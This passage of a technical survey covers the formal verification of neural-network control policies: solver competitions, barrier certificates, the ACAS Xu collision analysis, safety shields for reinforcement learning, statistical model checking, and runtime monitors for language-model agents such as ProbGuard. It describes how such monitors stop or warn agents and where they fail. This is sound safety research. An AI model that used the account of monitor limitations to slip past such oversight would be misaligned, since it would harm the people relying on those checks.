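How far a policy can be unrolled depends on the solver, and solvers have improved since 2021. An annual competition compares them on standard networks and equally priced hardware. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams took part. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that 13 tools took part, but Marabou did not enter. α,β-CROWN won. It includes the method of Zhou and colleagues. Vibecheck came second. Its developers created it in two months with an AI coding tool, Claude Code.

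The largest network in the 2026 competition has 138 million parameters, but this is weak evidence that a solver could verify a policy of that size. The network classifies images, and for such networks solvers are typically asked whether tiny changes to one picture can change its label. Most units stay on or off throughout such a narrow range of inputs. The networks closest to control problems are far smaller. Those for aircraft collision avoidance have 13,000 parameters and five inputs each, and their 186 queries share a six-hour time limit, or about two minutes per query.

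Marzari and colleagues compared several tools on policies for small control tasks, again checking one decision at a time. Tools that propagate bounds coped better than exact solvers as the number of queries grew. Marzari and colleagues say the field lacks standard benchmarks for behaviour over many steps. However, the 2026 competition introduced a file format in which one query can apply the same network several times, as unrolling requires.

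Faster solvers will probably allow a few more steps, not hundreds. In the worst case, each additional step of a 48-unit network multiplies the number of combinations by 2⁴⁸, or about 280 trillion. Aurora's times grew much more slowly, but still went from minutes to hours within two steps.

### Invariants and barrier certificates

An invariant removes the need to unroll. It is a set of states that contains every initial state and no bad state, and that no step can leave. Every run therefore stays in the set and never reaches a bad state.

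For the tank, the levels from 4 to 9 are an invariant. They include all the starting levels and no overflow levels. From a level between 4 and 8, the next level is between 5 and 9, and from a level between 8 and 9, it is between 7 and 9. Checking this invariant takes one copy of the network, while k-induction needed two.

Finding the invariant is the hard part, and no algorithm can do it for every system. Amir and colleagues automate part of the search. The user picks a quantity, such as the largest amount by which Aurora lowers its rate in good conditions, and the tool narrows down its value by binary search. If the solver finds an input that lowers the rate by 0.5 but none that lowers it by 1, the tool tries 0.75 next. Amir and colleagues call the resulting bounds invariants, but each bound describes a single decision, so turning it into a set that no run can leave takes further reasoning.

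For systems with continuous quantities, engineers often describe the set with a function b, called a barrier certificate. It must satisfy three conditions:

- b(x) ≤ 0 in every initial state;
- b(x) > 0 in every unsafe state;
- if b(x) ≤ 0, then b(x′) ≤ 0 for every possible next state x′.

For the tank, b(x) = |x − 6.5| − 2.5 works, because it is at most 0 exactly when x is between 4 and 9. If the system also moves between decisions, the third condition must limit b's rate of change.

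A barrier proves that the system stays safe, but not that it reaches its goal, since a system that never moves may also be safe. To prove progress, engineers use a Lyapunov function, a quantity that is never negative and falls by at least a fixed amount δ at every step until the system reaches its goal. If the function starts at 10 and δ is 0.1, the system reaches its goal within 100 steps.

Certificate functions are hard to write down for a complicated policy, so researchers train a second network to represent them. A solver looks for states that break the conditions, and the researchers add those states to the training data and repeat until the solver finds none. Elsaleh and colleagues did this for a policy that docks a spacecraft, in a model with four state variables. The resulting certificate shows that the spacecraft reaches its target and avoids unsafe states on the way.

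The loop produced 680 queries. Marabou solved 189 of them directly, but had to divide the range of inputs into smaller parts for the other 491. Starting afresh on each part took an average of 84.1 seconds per query, and two queries timed out. Reusing the combinations of units it had already found to be impossible cut the average to 43.9 seconds, with no timeouts, and reduced the total time for the 491 queries from about eleven and a half hours to six.

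A certificate covers runs of any length, which unrolling to a fixed depth can't do. But the solver has to reason about two networks together, one of which appears twice, at x and at x′. The method also needs equations of motion that the solver can handle. Marzari and colleagues conclude that certificates shift the burden of verification rather than remove it.

### Collision avoidance for aircraft

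The best-known networks in this field are those of ACAS Xu, the drone version of the ACAS X family of collision-avoidance systems. ACAS Xu advises a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or reports that the aircraft is clear of conflict.

The designers of ACAS X modelled encounters between two aircraft as an MDP and used dynamic programming, the principle behind value iteration, to compute a very large table of the best advisory for each situation. Because the table is a policy for an MDP, probabilistic model checking applies to it directly. Christian von Essen and Dimitra Giannakopoulou used this approach on ACAS X in 2014, and wrote their own tool because existing ones did not meet their needs. Such a check covers the table and the encounters in the model, but not a network that later replaces the table.

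A prototype replaced the table with 45 networks, compressing it by a factor of about 1,000. There is one network for each combination of the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft reach the same altitude. Each network has 300 ReLU units and takes as inputs the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and the speeds of both aircraft.

These networks became a standard test for solvers. A typical property is that if the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, the network commands a turn. Solvers can now prove many such properties quickly, but each property concerns one output of one network, and the system issues a new advisory every second. A network that alternated between weak left and weak right turns would satisfy the example property at every step, yet the aircraft would fly almost straight ahead and collide.

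Unrolling the whole encounter is out of reach. A flight of 159 seconds would need 159 copies of a network, with 47,700 ReLU units, and the geometry of turning aircraft is not linear. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, worked backwards from the collisions instead:

1. Divide all collisions, meaning all states in which the aircraft are at the same altitude and less than 500 feet apart, into about 1.27 million cells.
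2. For each cell, compute exactly where the aircraft could have been one second earlier under a given advisory.
3. Round those positions, headings and speeds to a grid, and run the network on each grid point. Keep the points where it really gives that advisory.
4. Repeat from step 2 until no points are left, or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, where the system is not yet active.

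If no points are left for any cell, the system with rounded inputs is safe. If the search gets back to a distance above 60,760 feet, it has found a complete flight that ends in a collision. The method runs the networks without analyzing their units, so their size and type hardly matter.

Bak and Tran made assumptions that favour the system. The other aircraft flies straight at a constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the drone follows every advisory immediately. Even so, the search usually found a collision in less than a minute. When they replayed the flights without rounding, the original networks also let the aircraft collide.

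In one of these flights, the drone is already moving away from the other aircraft's path when the system turns it back, causing a collision that would not have happened without the system. In another, the advisory switches from weak left to strong right a few seconds before impact, just as the angle to the other aircraft jumps from −180° to 180°. This jump changes the network's input even though the direction has hardly changed, and Bak and Tran consider it the likely cause.

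A good policy should usually have room to avoid the intruder in these encounters, even though many involve a slow drone and a fast intruder. At 1,200 feet per second, an intruder takes about 50 seconds to cover 60,760 feet. In that time, even a drone flying at 100 feet per second travels about 5,000 feet, ten times the distance that counts as a collision.

Random simulation could easily have missed most of these cases. In 1.5 million simulated encounters between aircraft at the same altitude, Bak and Tran found 17 collisions on average, or one in about 88,000. When the aircraft started at different altitudes, about one encounter in 21 million ended in a collision. None of the simulated collisions involved a drone flying faster than 453 feet per second, but the backward search found a collision at 964 feet per second.

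They also proved the system safe for part of the operating range, where the drone flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second and the intruder flies at any speed. The proof took 32 minutes and covered 3.7 million cases. It applies to the version with rounded inputs, so the software on the aircraft would have to include the rounding. An earlier analysis, which used abstraction on a simpler system with both speeds fixed, had taken 227 hours of processor time. At the same two speeds, the backward search took about a minute on the larger networks.

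The results concern an early prototype, not any system in service, but they show why verifying each advisory separately does not prove a flight safe. Every advisory can satisfy its own requirement while the sequence of advisories leads to a collision. Only an analysis that includes the motion of both aircraft can rule that out.

### Real numbers and floating-point numbers

Most of these proofs treat a network as a formula over real numbers. When a computer runs the network, it rounds after every operation, usually to about seven significant digits, so the result can depend on the order of the operations. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, while doing the subtraction first gives 1. Differences in real networks are usually far smaller, but if two actions have almost equal scores, even a tiny one can change which action the network picks,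 and the real run may then differ completely from the one in the proof.

The verification competition has had to deal with this problem because a tool loses 150 points for a wrong answer and gains only 10 for a correct one. In earlier years, a counterexample could break the constraints by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property while another reported a counterexample, and both answers could count as correct. Since 2026, the input has to satisfy its constraints exactly, and the organisers compute the output by running the network in a fixed software environment. If the output violates the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but its answer can't overturn another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues say that borderline cases may still come out differently on other software.

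An engineer can reduce the risk by proving a stronger property, for example that the safe action's score is ahead by at least 0.001. The margin has to be larger than any rounding error in the network, and bounding that error takes a separate calculation. PyRAT, which came third in 2026, accounts for rounding errors when it runs on an ordinary processor.

Bak and Tran avoid part of the problem by running the actual networks on each grid point. If the aircraft uses the same software and the same rounding to the grid, its advisories will match those in the proof. Their method still uses linear programming to compute where the aircraft could have been, and that calculation has its own rounding errors.

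## Blocking unsafe actions at run time with a shield

When a solver or model checker finds that a network is unsafe, the engineer has a counterexample but no safe controller. A shield can provide one by storing the safe actions for each state of a model and letting the agent choose only among them. The engineer doesn't have to prove anything about the network, so its size and type don't matter.

### Solving a safety game

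Chapter 27 of the Handbook treats the controller and its environment as opponents in a game. The agent picks actions, the environment can respond in any way the model permits, and the agent loses if the system ever enters an unsafe state. An algorithm finds the states from which the agent can always avoid this:

1. Start with the set of unsafe states.
2. Add every state in which, whatever the agent does, the environment has a response that leads into the set.
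3. Repeat step 2 until there is nothing left to add.

The states outside the final set form the winning region. The shield allows an action only if every possible response keeps the system inside this region. The region is therefore an invariant, which the shield enforces regardless of the action the network selects.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) applied this to learning agents. One of their examples is a hot-water tank that must neither run dry nor reach 100 litres. Its valve, when open, lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, and users draw up to 1 litre per second. The valve must keep each new setting for three seconds to limit wear.

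In whole litres, the level is unsafe from 98 up if the valve has to stay open for one more second, because the tank could then reach 100. With two more seconds the limit is 96, and with three it is 94. The shield therefore blocks the valve from opening at 94 litres or more. It also blocks the valve from closing below 4 litres, because three seconds of use could then empty the tank.

The agent's task is to save energy, but it is not given the relationship between the heater's consumption and the water level. The shield doesn't require this information either. Its game has 602 states, and computing it took less than a second.

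Alshiekh and colleagues also proved that the shield interferes as little as its model allows, blocking an action only when some environment consistent with the model could then cause a violation. But the game, like bounded model checking, does not account for probabilities.

### Allowing a small risk

On slippery ice, every move may carry some risk, so the winning region can be empty. For each action, a probabilistic shield computes the probability of staying safe over the next h steps if the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards. This is an ordinary model-checking query. The shield allows an action if its probability is at least a fraction δ of the safest action's probability.

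If a car is close behind a lorry and h is 10, the cut-off is 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.891 for δ = 0.9 and about 0.960 for δ = 0.97.

| Action | Best probability of staying safe | δ = 0.9 | δ = 0.97 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 0.99 | allowed | allowed |
| Keep speed | 0.95 | allowed | blocked |
| Accelerate | 0.80 | blocked | blocked |

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) instead compares the probabilities of a violation. Its shield allows an action if δ times the action's risk is no more than the lowest risk available. The lowest risk for the car is 0.01, so with δ = 0.9 the cut-off is 0.01 / 0.9, or about 0.011, and the car may only brake. With δ = 0.1 the cut-off is 0.1, and the car may also keep its speed.

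The difference is largest when the best action has no risk. The rule of Jansen and colleagues then blocks every risky action for any δ above 0, while the rule in the table, with δ = 0.9, allows a risk of up to 10%. An engineer who copies a value of δ from a paper should check which rule it belongs to.

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* uses an absolute limit on risk instead of a ratio. Its Python library, TempestPy, takes a PRISM model, a query such as `Pmin=? [ F<=15 "unsafe" ]` and a threshold such as 0.05. With these inputs, it blocks any action whose risk within 15 steps exceeds 0.05.

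### Rewards and exploration under a shield

A shield can act before or after the agent's choice. A pre-shield gives the agent a list of allowed actions, which requires a training algorithm that accepts such lists. A post-shield lets the agent choose and replaces an unsafe choice with a safe one. It works with any training algorithm and with a network that is already trained.

When a post-shield replaces an action, the designer has to decide how to reward the agent. If the agent receives a penalty for its original choice, it tends to avoid that choice in future, but this isn't guaranteed. If it receives the reward for the replacement action, it may keep choosing the unsafe one, since the shield always corrects it. A pre-shielded agent never tries the blocked actions, so it learns nothing about them. In all these cases the shield has to stay on after training, and anyone who checks the network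 without it is checking a different policy from the one in use.

In the experiments of Alshiekh and colleagues, blocking unsafe actions mostly made learning faster because the agent wasted fewer attempts on accidents, although blocking also restricts exploration, which could make learning worse. A simulated car without a shield was still crashing into walls at the end of training, while the shielded car never crashed. In the submarine game Seaquest, the shield prevented every violation of two rules about surfacing without changing the scores. The network's only input was the screen, but the shield received depth, oxygen and rescued divers directly from the simulator, so a real submarine would need reliable sensors for all three.

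In a grid world with a moving opponent, the only shielded agent that found the shortest route proposed three actions in order of preference at each step and received no penalty when the shield rejected one. The shielded agents that received penalties or proposed only one action found worse routes.

Jansen and colleagues tested their shield on Pac-Man, in which players collect dots in a maze while ghosts chase them. The scores and wins below are averages over 300 training games.

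| Maze | Ghosts | Time to compute the shield | Score without / with shield | Games won without / with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | 10 minutes | −360 / 535 | 4% / 84% |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | 18 minutes | −196 / 254 | 4% / 40% |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | 1 hour | −221 / −41 | 1% / 7% |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | 5.5 hours | −129 / 340 | 0% / 0% |

With three or four ghosts, a shield that looks ten steps ahead cannot stop the ghosts from surrounding the player. It only delays the end of the game, so the player collects more dots.

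The tools have become easier to use since then. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* includes a set of grid worlds with automatically generated PRISM models, so the shield's model matches the training environment. In one of them, slippery tiles lie next to lava. Without a shield, the agent learned to reach the goal reasonably well but kept falling into the lava throughout training. With a shield whose risk limit was 0.01 or 0.001, it rarely fell in. In another, the agent had to evade a patrolling opponent. It never learned to do so without a shield, but with one it quickly reached the goal.

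### Why the model can be small, and when it explodes again

The full Pac-Man environment has roughly 10⁵⁰ states, mainly because each dot can be present or eaten. The dots affect the score but not Pac-Man's safety, so the model can leave them out, which reduces it to about 10¹² states.

That is still too many, so Jansen and colleagues build a separate model for each decision, containing only what can happen in the next ten steps. Each model has about a million states. The largest maze needed 269,426 model-checking runs, which can be done in parallel. A short horizon also suits a model estimated from data, because the model's errors accumulate over time. Over an unlimited horizon, the ghosts would often catch the player with probability 1 whatever it does, so the shield could not tell safer actions from riskier ones.

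State explosion returns with more agents or a longer horizon. On an open grid, an agent that moves one cell per step can reach up to 221 cells in ten steps and 841 in twenty. A player and four ghosts can therefore have up to 221⁵ (about 5 × 10¹¹) arrangements for ten steps, and about 800 times as many for twenty. Walls reduce these numbers, but the number of arrangements still grows rapidly as agents or steps are added.

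To avoid this growth, Jansen and colleagues compute the risk from each ghost separately and combine the results. This can make a position look safer than it is. Suppose the player is in a corridor with one ghost approaching from each end. The player can escape either ghost by running away from it, so each separate calculation includes an escape, but no move escapes both. This may be another reason the shield did so badly against several ghosts.

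*Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (2020) analyses actions over a finite horizon while the agent is running, rather than in advance. This avoids computation for situations that never arise, but each analysis has to finish before the agent must act. TempestPy lists every state explicitly, so it can handle only small models. Its developers plan to add symbolic methods.

### Running the shield only where the network needs it

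A shield stored as a table needs only a lookup at each step. With continuous inputs, a shield may have to solve constraints before every action, which is slow. *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Corsi, Amir and colleagues, 2024) reduces this delay by first proving as much as possible about the network.

Of more than 250 agents trained to steer a particle around obstacles, the best five had no collisions in 100 random trials, yet a network solver found unsafe inputs for all five. A shield that ran at every step prevented all collisions but made the agents 31 to 40 times slower, although it changed only 5% to 11% of their actions.

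The method divides the network's input space into regions and uses sampling to estimate which of them are safe. The solver Marabou then tries to prove each estimate, and any region where it finds a counterexample counts as unsafe. This left about 60,000 unsafe regions on average, too many to search at every step, so the method merges them into fewer, larger ones. The merged regions may include some safe inputs, which only makes the shield run more often than necessary.

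The shield then had to run on only 29% to 45% of steps, and the slowdown fell to a factor of 13 to 21.5. The proofs took about two hours per network. In a second task, with a robot in an unknown arena, Corsi and colleagues skipped the proofs to save time. The slowdown fell from a factor of about 4.5 to between 1.5 and 3.6, but those figures have only a statistical guarantee.

If the solver proves that the network picks an action the shield would have allowed, every step stays in the winning region and the whole run is safe. A weaker property of single decisions would not rule out unsafe runs, such as those in which the ACAS Xu prototypes collided.

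### When the model is wrong

All these guarantees hold only for the model. If the tank's valve actually lets in 3 litres per second, the shield will still permit opening it at 93 litres, which can bring the level to 102.

In the construction by Alshiekh and colleagues, the shield has to guarantee safety only while the environment behaves as the model allows. Once the environment does something the model rules out, the game counts as won. From then on every action counts as safe, and the shield blocks nothing. The software should therefore raise an alarm and switch to a backup controller at that point.

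A wrong model can even make a shield harmful. In the sepsis study, the shield replaced every treatment that was not optimal in a model estimated from old hospital records. If that model ranks two treatments in the wrong order, such a shield would replace the better one with the worse.

One way to handle uncertainty in the model is to assume the worst. An engineer can let an opponent choose the uncertain reactions, as TempestPy does for the patrolling agent, or use ranges of probabilities. If the estimated risk of an action is 0.05 but the data are consistent with anything from 0.02 to 0.12, a shield with a limit of 0.1 should block it. Another way is to improve the model as data come in. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) bases the shield on a learned MDP, and *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026)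 deals with agents that train only on recorded data. However, the model is least accurate early in learning, when the agent explores most.

### No safe action left, or too few

If the model is right, every state in the winning region of a safety game has a safe action. A shield with an absolute risk limit, however, can reach a state where every action exceeds the limit. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) calls such a state dangerous if no violation has happened yet. The usual fallback is the action with the lowest risk, or a fixed one such as braking. Either is sensible, but still exceeds the limit. A shield with a relative threshold always allows the lowest-risk action, however high that risk is.

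A shield can also block too much. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) gives an example on a small slippery grid, where an agent had a 0.125 probability of falling into a pit and the permitted limit was 0.2. A classical shield, which allows no avoidable risk, still blocked 98% of the agent's choices.

When the agent stops making progress, Jansen and colleagues lower δ a little to allow more actions, and restore it once progress resumes. This needs no new computation, but it relaxes the safety requirement because the agent is stuck, which an engineer may not want in a dangerous situation. A shield also doesn't make the agent finish its task. In the safe-or-risk example, it would let the agent wait for ever. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) addresses this by repairing the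 specification so that progress remains possible.

Over-caution is hard to spot in a large table. For a car on a three-lane motorway, the shield of Rieder and colleagues has 232,216 entries. A decision tree with 57 nodes classifies the states as safe, critical, dangerous or unsafe. In critical states, the shield allows only some of the actions. Other trees, with 45 nodes on average, show which actions the shield allows within one group of states. For a blocked action, the tool can also list the most likely runs to an accident until their total probability exceeds the limit. On an icy grid with a limit of 0.075, the runs it listed for one blocked move had a total probability of 0.08. Rieder and colleagues have not yet tested whether people understand these explanations.

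### Small risks that add up

A shield that checks each action separately does not limit the risk over a whole run. If each of 100 decisions carries a 1% risk of failure, the probability that the agent fails at some point in the run is about 0.63.

Heck and colleagues illustrate the problem with a three-step example. At each of the first two steps, the agent chooses between a harmless action and a risky one that fails with probability 0.1. The last step fails with probability 0.1 whatever the agent does. Taking the risky action once gives a total failure probability of 0.19, and taking it twice gives 0.271. A shield of the kind Jansen and colleagues use, with δ = 0.5, allows the risky action both times. To keep the total below 0.2, the shield would have to record whether the agent has already taken the risky action.

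Heck and colleagues prove that, for risk limits strictly between 0 and 1, no shield, even one with memory, can guarantee the limit in every MDP and also leave every permitted policy alone. Their proof works like this. Suppose a coin toss sends a robot to room A or room B, each with a harmless button and a fatal one, and the permitted risk is 0.5. A policy that presses the fatal button in only one of the rooms is within the limit, but a policy that presses it in both always fails. When the robot is about to press the fatal button in room A, the shield has no information about what it would have done in room B, so the shield must either block a permitted policy or let a forbidden one through.

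There are several compromises. A pessimistic shield assumes the worst about the room the robot didn't enter and blocks both fatal buttons. An optimistic shield assumes the best and allows both, so the total risk can exceed the limit. A third kind starts by allowing only the safest actions, then adds choices that the agent has tried to make, as long as the total risk stays within the limit. If the robot tries to press the fatal button in room A before the one in room B, the shield allows the button in room A from the next run onwards and never allows the one in room B. Allowing a button in the same run that the robot first tries it would be unsafe, because the robot could then press whichever fatal button it came to.

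In a power-management task that limited the probability of failure to 0.01, an additive version of the δ-shield allowed every action, and the agent failed with probability 0.479. The shield that grows from run to run kept the failure probability at about 0.01 while allowing 79% of the agent's choices. It handled at least 700 decisions per second on all four test models, the largest of which has 87,000 states. Heck and colleagues also built such shields in advance from recorded choices. In most cases, these shields were nearly as permissive after 40,000 construction steps as they ever became.

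An engineer who prefers a simpler shield can still use a model checker to compute the probability of failure with that shield in place. A network and a fixed, memoryless shield together form one policy, so the checker can analyze the Markov chain this policy induces, provided the chain fits in the computer's memory.

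## Sampling runs of large policies, and the case of language-model agents

If the Markov chain of a policy is too large to build, an engineer can still simulate it. Statistical model checking simulates many runs, evaluates the formula on each, and reports the share of runs that satisfy it, with a stated error and confidence. A tool needs memory for only one run at a time, so it can handle a model with billions of states, or infinitely many. But the result is an estimate instead of a proof, and is least informative about rare failures.

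### How many runs an estimate needs

Suppose that a formula holds with probability p, and that it holds on a share q of n independent runs. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, guarantees that q differs from p by more than ε with probability at most δ, provided that

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

At 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(2/δ) is about 3.689. For an error of 0.01, dividing this by 2 × 0.01² gives 18,445 runs. Reducing the error a hundredfold, to 0.0001, takes ten thousand times as many runs, about 184 million. The formula does not depend on the number of states or the size of the network.

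The formula allows for the hardest case, p = 0.5, and fewer runs are enough when p is close to 0 or 1. By the normal approximation, an error of 0.01 takes about 9,600 runs if p is 0.5 and only 380 if p is 0.01. When p is 0.01, however, that error is as large as the probability itself. Estimating a probability of 0.001 to within a tenth of its value takes about 384,000 runs, and the same relative accuracy for a probability of one in a million takes about 384 million.

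Often the simulation shows no failures. A policy that fails with probability p on each run completes n independent runs without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops to 0.05 when p is about 3/n. After n runs without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure probability is therefore about 3/n. A thousand such runs give a limit of 0.003. A limit of one in a hundred million takes about 300 million runs, or nine and a half years on one processor at one second per run. Importance sampling can reduce the number of runs by making failures more common in the simulation and correcting the estimate afterwards, but the engineer has to know roughly how failures happen.

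### Simulating a neural policy

In deep statistical model checking, which Klauck developed with Timo Gros and others, the simulator queries the network at every step and takes the action the network returns. If that action is unavailable, the run counts as stalled, whereas COOL-MC would continue with a different action. The method treats the network as a black box but, as Mazouni and colleagues note, needs an executable formal model of the task. In principle it also suits recurrent networks, because the simulator doesn't need to detect repeated states.

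Klauck tested the method on Racetrack, where a car must reach a finish line without hitting a wall and each acceleration fails with probability 0.2. She estimated the probability of reaching the finish from every cell of the map, with an error of 0.01 and 95% confidence, and coloured the map accordingly. The maps showed faults that the learning curves did not. In one case, 20,000 further training episodes slightly raised the average return, but the probability of reaching the finish fell below 0.25 in an area near the start. On a ring-shaped map, a network that always trained from the start line happened to find the lower route first and never learned to drive in the upper part.

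*Formally-Sharp DAgger for MCTS* (2023) recommends the same kind of check for networks that imitate an expert, because a network that makes mostly correct decisions can still make a fatal mistake.

To test how the method scales, Klauck divided one map into ever finer cells, until the MDP had almost 150 million states. The number of runs needed per starting cell hardly changed, but the time per cell grew roughly in proportion to the length of the track because each run took more steps. Half-trained networks took the longest to check, since their runs are the least predictable. The whole study still used 114,129 hours of processing time because it covered every cell of every map for many networks.

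Checking many cells also lowers the confidence that every estimate is accurate. At 95% confidence per cell, up to one estimate in twenty may be off by more than 0.01, or about 50 on a map with 990 cells. An engineer who wants 95% confidence that all 990 are within 0.01 can divide the permitted 5% chance of error equally among them. By Hoeffding's inequality, each cell then needs about 53,000 runs instead of 18,445.

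A simulator also needs a rule for when to end a run. A car that drives in circles never crashes or finishes, so Klauck limited runs to 10,000 steps. If a policy normally takes longer than that, the estimate applies only to the steps within the limit.

Marzari and colleagues describe a similar relaxation for single decisions. A tool bounds the probability that an input in a region triggers an unsafe action, instead of proving that none does. This scales better than proof, but it doesn't account for an opponent who picks the worst input.

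### Choices that chance does not make

A trained policy fixes the agent's choices, but the model may leave other choices open, such as an opponent's moves. A simulator must also fix these, and Klauck notes that many tools pick at random with equal probability. In the safe-or-risk example, this again gives a failure probability of 0.38, although the probability can range from 0 to 0.5 depending on how the open choices are made.

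D'Argenio, Hartmanns and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Objective Statistical Model Checking using Lightweight Strategy Sampling*, sample the policies too. They represent each policy by a 32-bit number. When the simulator reaches a state with k available actions, a hash function turns this number and the state into a new number, whose remainder after division by k selects the action. Each policy therefore always takes the same action in a given state, and the tool doesn't have to store a table of actions. The tool tries up to several thousand policies and keeps those with the best trade-offs between two or more aims.

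Exact tools reached the one-hour time limit on most of the largest models, while sampling usually took less than a minute. The quality of the sampled results varied widely. In a model of a submarine searching for treasure, with 26 million states, the sampled trade-offs were within a factor of 1.7 to 3.1 of the best ones. In a model about carrying breakable bottles, with 41 million states, the factor was between 43 and 117. On another model, with only 3,460 states, an exact tool took 0.1 seconds, but sampling did not finish in ten minutes.

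A sampled policy does well only if it is right in every state that matters. If there are 20 such states with two actions each, about one policy in a million is right in all of them, and ten thousand samples have about a 1% chance of including one. D'Argenio and colleagues can guarantee, with a stated confidence, that the trade-offs they found are achievable, but no finite number of samples shows that there are no better ones. Similarly, an engineer who samples an opponent's strategies may find a dangerous one but cannot show that none exists.

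### Language models as policies

A language model can act as a policy if a program describes each state in words and reads an action from the reply. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) extends COOL-MC to such policies. The extended tool queries the language model in every reachable state and passes the resulting chain to Storm. The language model sees only the current state, and a fixed random seed makes it give the same reply to the same prompt. The table gives the probability of failure for five small open models and for networks trained by reinforcement learning.

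| Policy | Taxi runs out of fuel | Agent falls through the ice | Trader goes bankrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 0 | 0.98 | no result after 5 hours |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1 | 0.97 | 0.15 |
| Gemma 3n | 1 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Trained network | 0 | 0.18 | 0 |

Mistral's agent never reaches the goal on the ice, so its 0 there is not a success. Its chain has only four states, and the goal is at least six moves from the start. A chain of this size is consistent with a policy that always replies "up", under which the agent would slide back and forth along the top row forever. DeepSeek's 0 for the taxi also needs care, because in two of the chain's six states the program could not read a valid action from the reply and used a default instead.

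These models were small even for 2025, so their failure rates don't show what current models can do. Their running times are more informative. The largest chain had 691 states and took 678 seconds, or about one second per state. DeepSeek, which writes out its reasoning before it replies, took more than four hours for the 17 states of Frozen Lake. The million-state collision chain from 2022 would take almost 12 days at one second per state, and more than 28 years at DeepSeek's speed.

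The result also depends on the exact prompt, the seed and the rule for reading replies. If the deployed system samples its replies at random, it follows a different policy from the one checked. Gross and colleagues could not check that policy because their software did not provide the probabilities of possible replies. It takes far less computation to have a language model write the weights of a small network once, as in Gross's experiments, and then query only that network in each state.

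### Text generation as a Markov chain

Where the probabilities are available, text generation itself is a Markov chain. A state is the text so far, and each transition adds a token (a word or part of a word). A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token continuations.

*Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) describes a tool that keeps only the most likely tokens at each step. It adds tokens in order of probability until their total probability reaches a threshold α or there are k of them, and assigns the remaining probability to a final state where the text ends. A separate program scores each text, for instance by counting words for men and women or by measuring its similarity to a copyrighted work. Storm then computes the probability of reaching a text with a given score.

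The language model Gemma needs three tokens on average to reach a total probability of 0.9. With three tokens per step, ten steps give 59,049 texts, which are easy to check. But if each step keeps exactly 0.9 of the probability, only 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, remains after ten steps. Suppose the check gives a probability of 0.02 for biased text. The true probability could be anything from 0.02 to 0.67, because the check leaves out the other 65%. The 0.02 is exact for the shortened process but only a lower bound for the language model. Keeping 0.99 per step would leave out less than 10%, but would usually require many more tokens at each step.

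### Predicting violations from an agent's logs

Language-model agents use tools and react to what happens, so their behaviour depends on more than a prompt. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) learns a Markov chain from logs of such an agent. An expert first chooses a few true-or-false statements, such as "the stove is on" and "the agent is in the kitchen". Each combination of truth values is a state, and the transition probabilities come from counts in the logs. In one example, the agent was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times and turned it on next 31 times, a probability of about 0.17. The tool also adds one to the count of every transition the expert considers possible, so that those missing from the logs don't get probability 0.

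PRISM uses the chain to compute the probability that the agent will stay safe from a given state, and the monitor looks up this probability for the current state while the agent works. If the probability is below a threshold, the monitor either stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt. Wang and colleagues tested this on simulated household tasks with an agent based on GPT-4o-mini.

| Monitor | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
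|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop if the probability of staying safe is below 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop if it is below 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn if it is below 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Stopping the agent at the strict threshold prevented most violations, but mainly because it kept the agent from doing most of its work. Warnings struck a better balance between safety and completed work, though one run in seven was still unsafe.

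They also applied the monitor to Apollo, a self-driving system that doesn't use a language model. With a threshold of 0.3, it gave no false alarms on safe drives and warned of every violation, between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds ahead, though the shortest warning is too short to be useful. With a threshold of 0.7, it gave its longest warning, 38.66 seconds before a collision, but also raised an alarm on every safe drive.

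Each chain came from only 30 logged runs. Wang and colleagues calculate that, for an error of 0.1 with 95% confidence, the household chains would need between 530 and 100,000 runs for a guarantee covering all formulas at once. A guarantee for the single formula that the monitor uses needs 185 to 1,016 runs. Hoeffding's inequality gives the figure of 185 for that error, and an error of about 0.25 for 30 runs. The monitor was useful in the tests without such a guarantee, but its probabilities are rough.

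More data would not correct a poor choice of statements. Suppose someone asks the agent to fetch a parcel in half of the runs, and it then leaves the stove unattended with probability 0.8. In the other half, it never leaves the stove unattended. If no statement records the request, both cases are the same state, and the learned chain gives each a risk of 0.4. A monitor that steps in when the probability of staying safe is below 0.5 would do nothing, because the chain puts that probability at 0.6, although it is only 0.2 when the agent has been asked to fetch the parcel. An abstraction in the Handbook's sense would include the worse case, whereas the learned chain averages over both. Wang and colleagues say that their guarantee bounds the estimation error but not errors of this kind.

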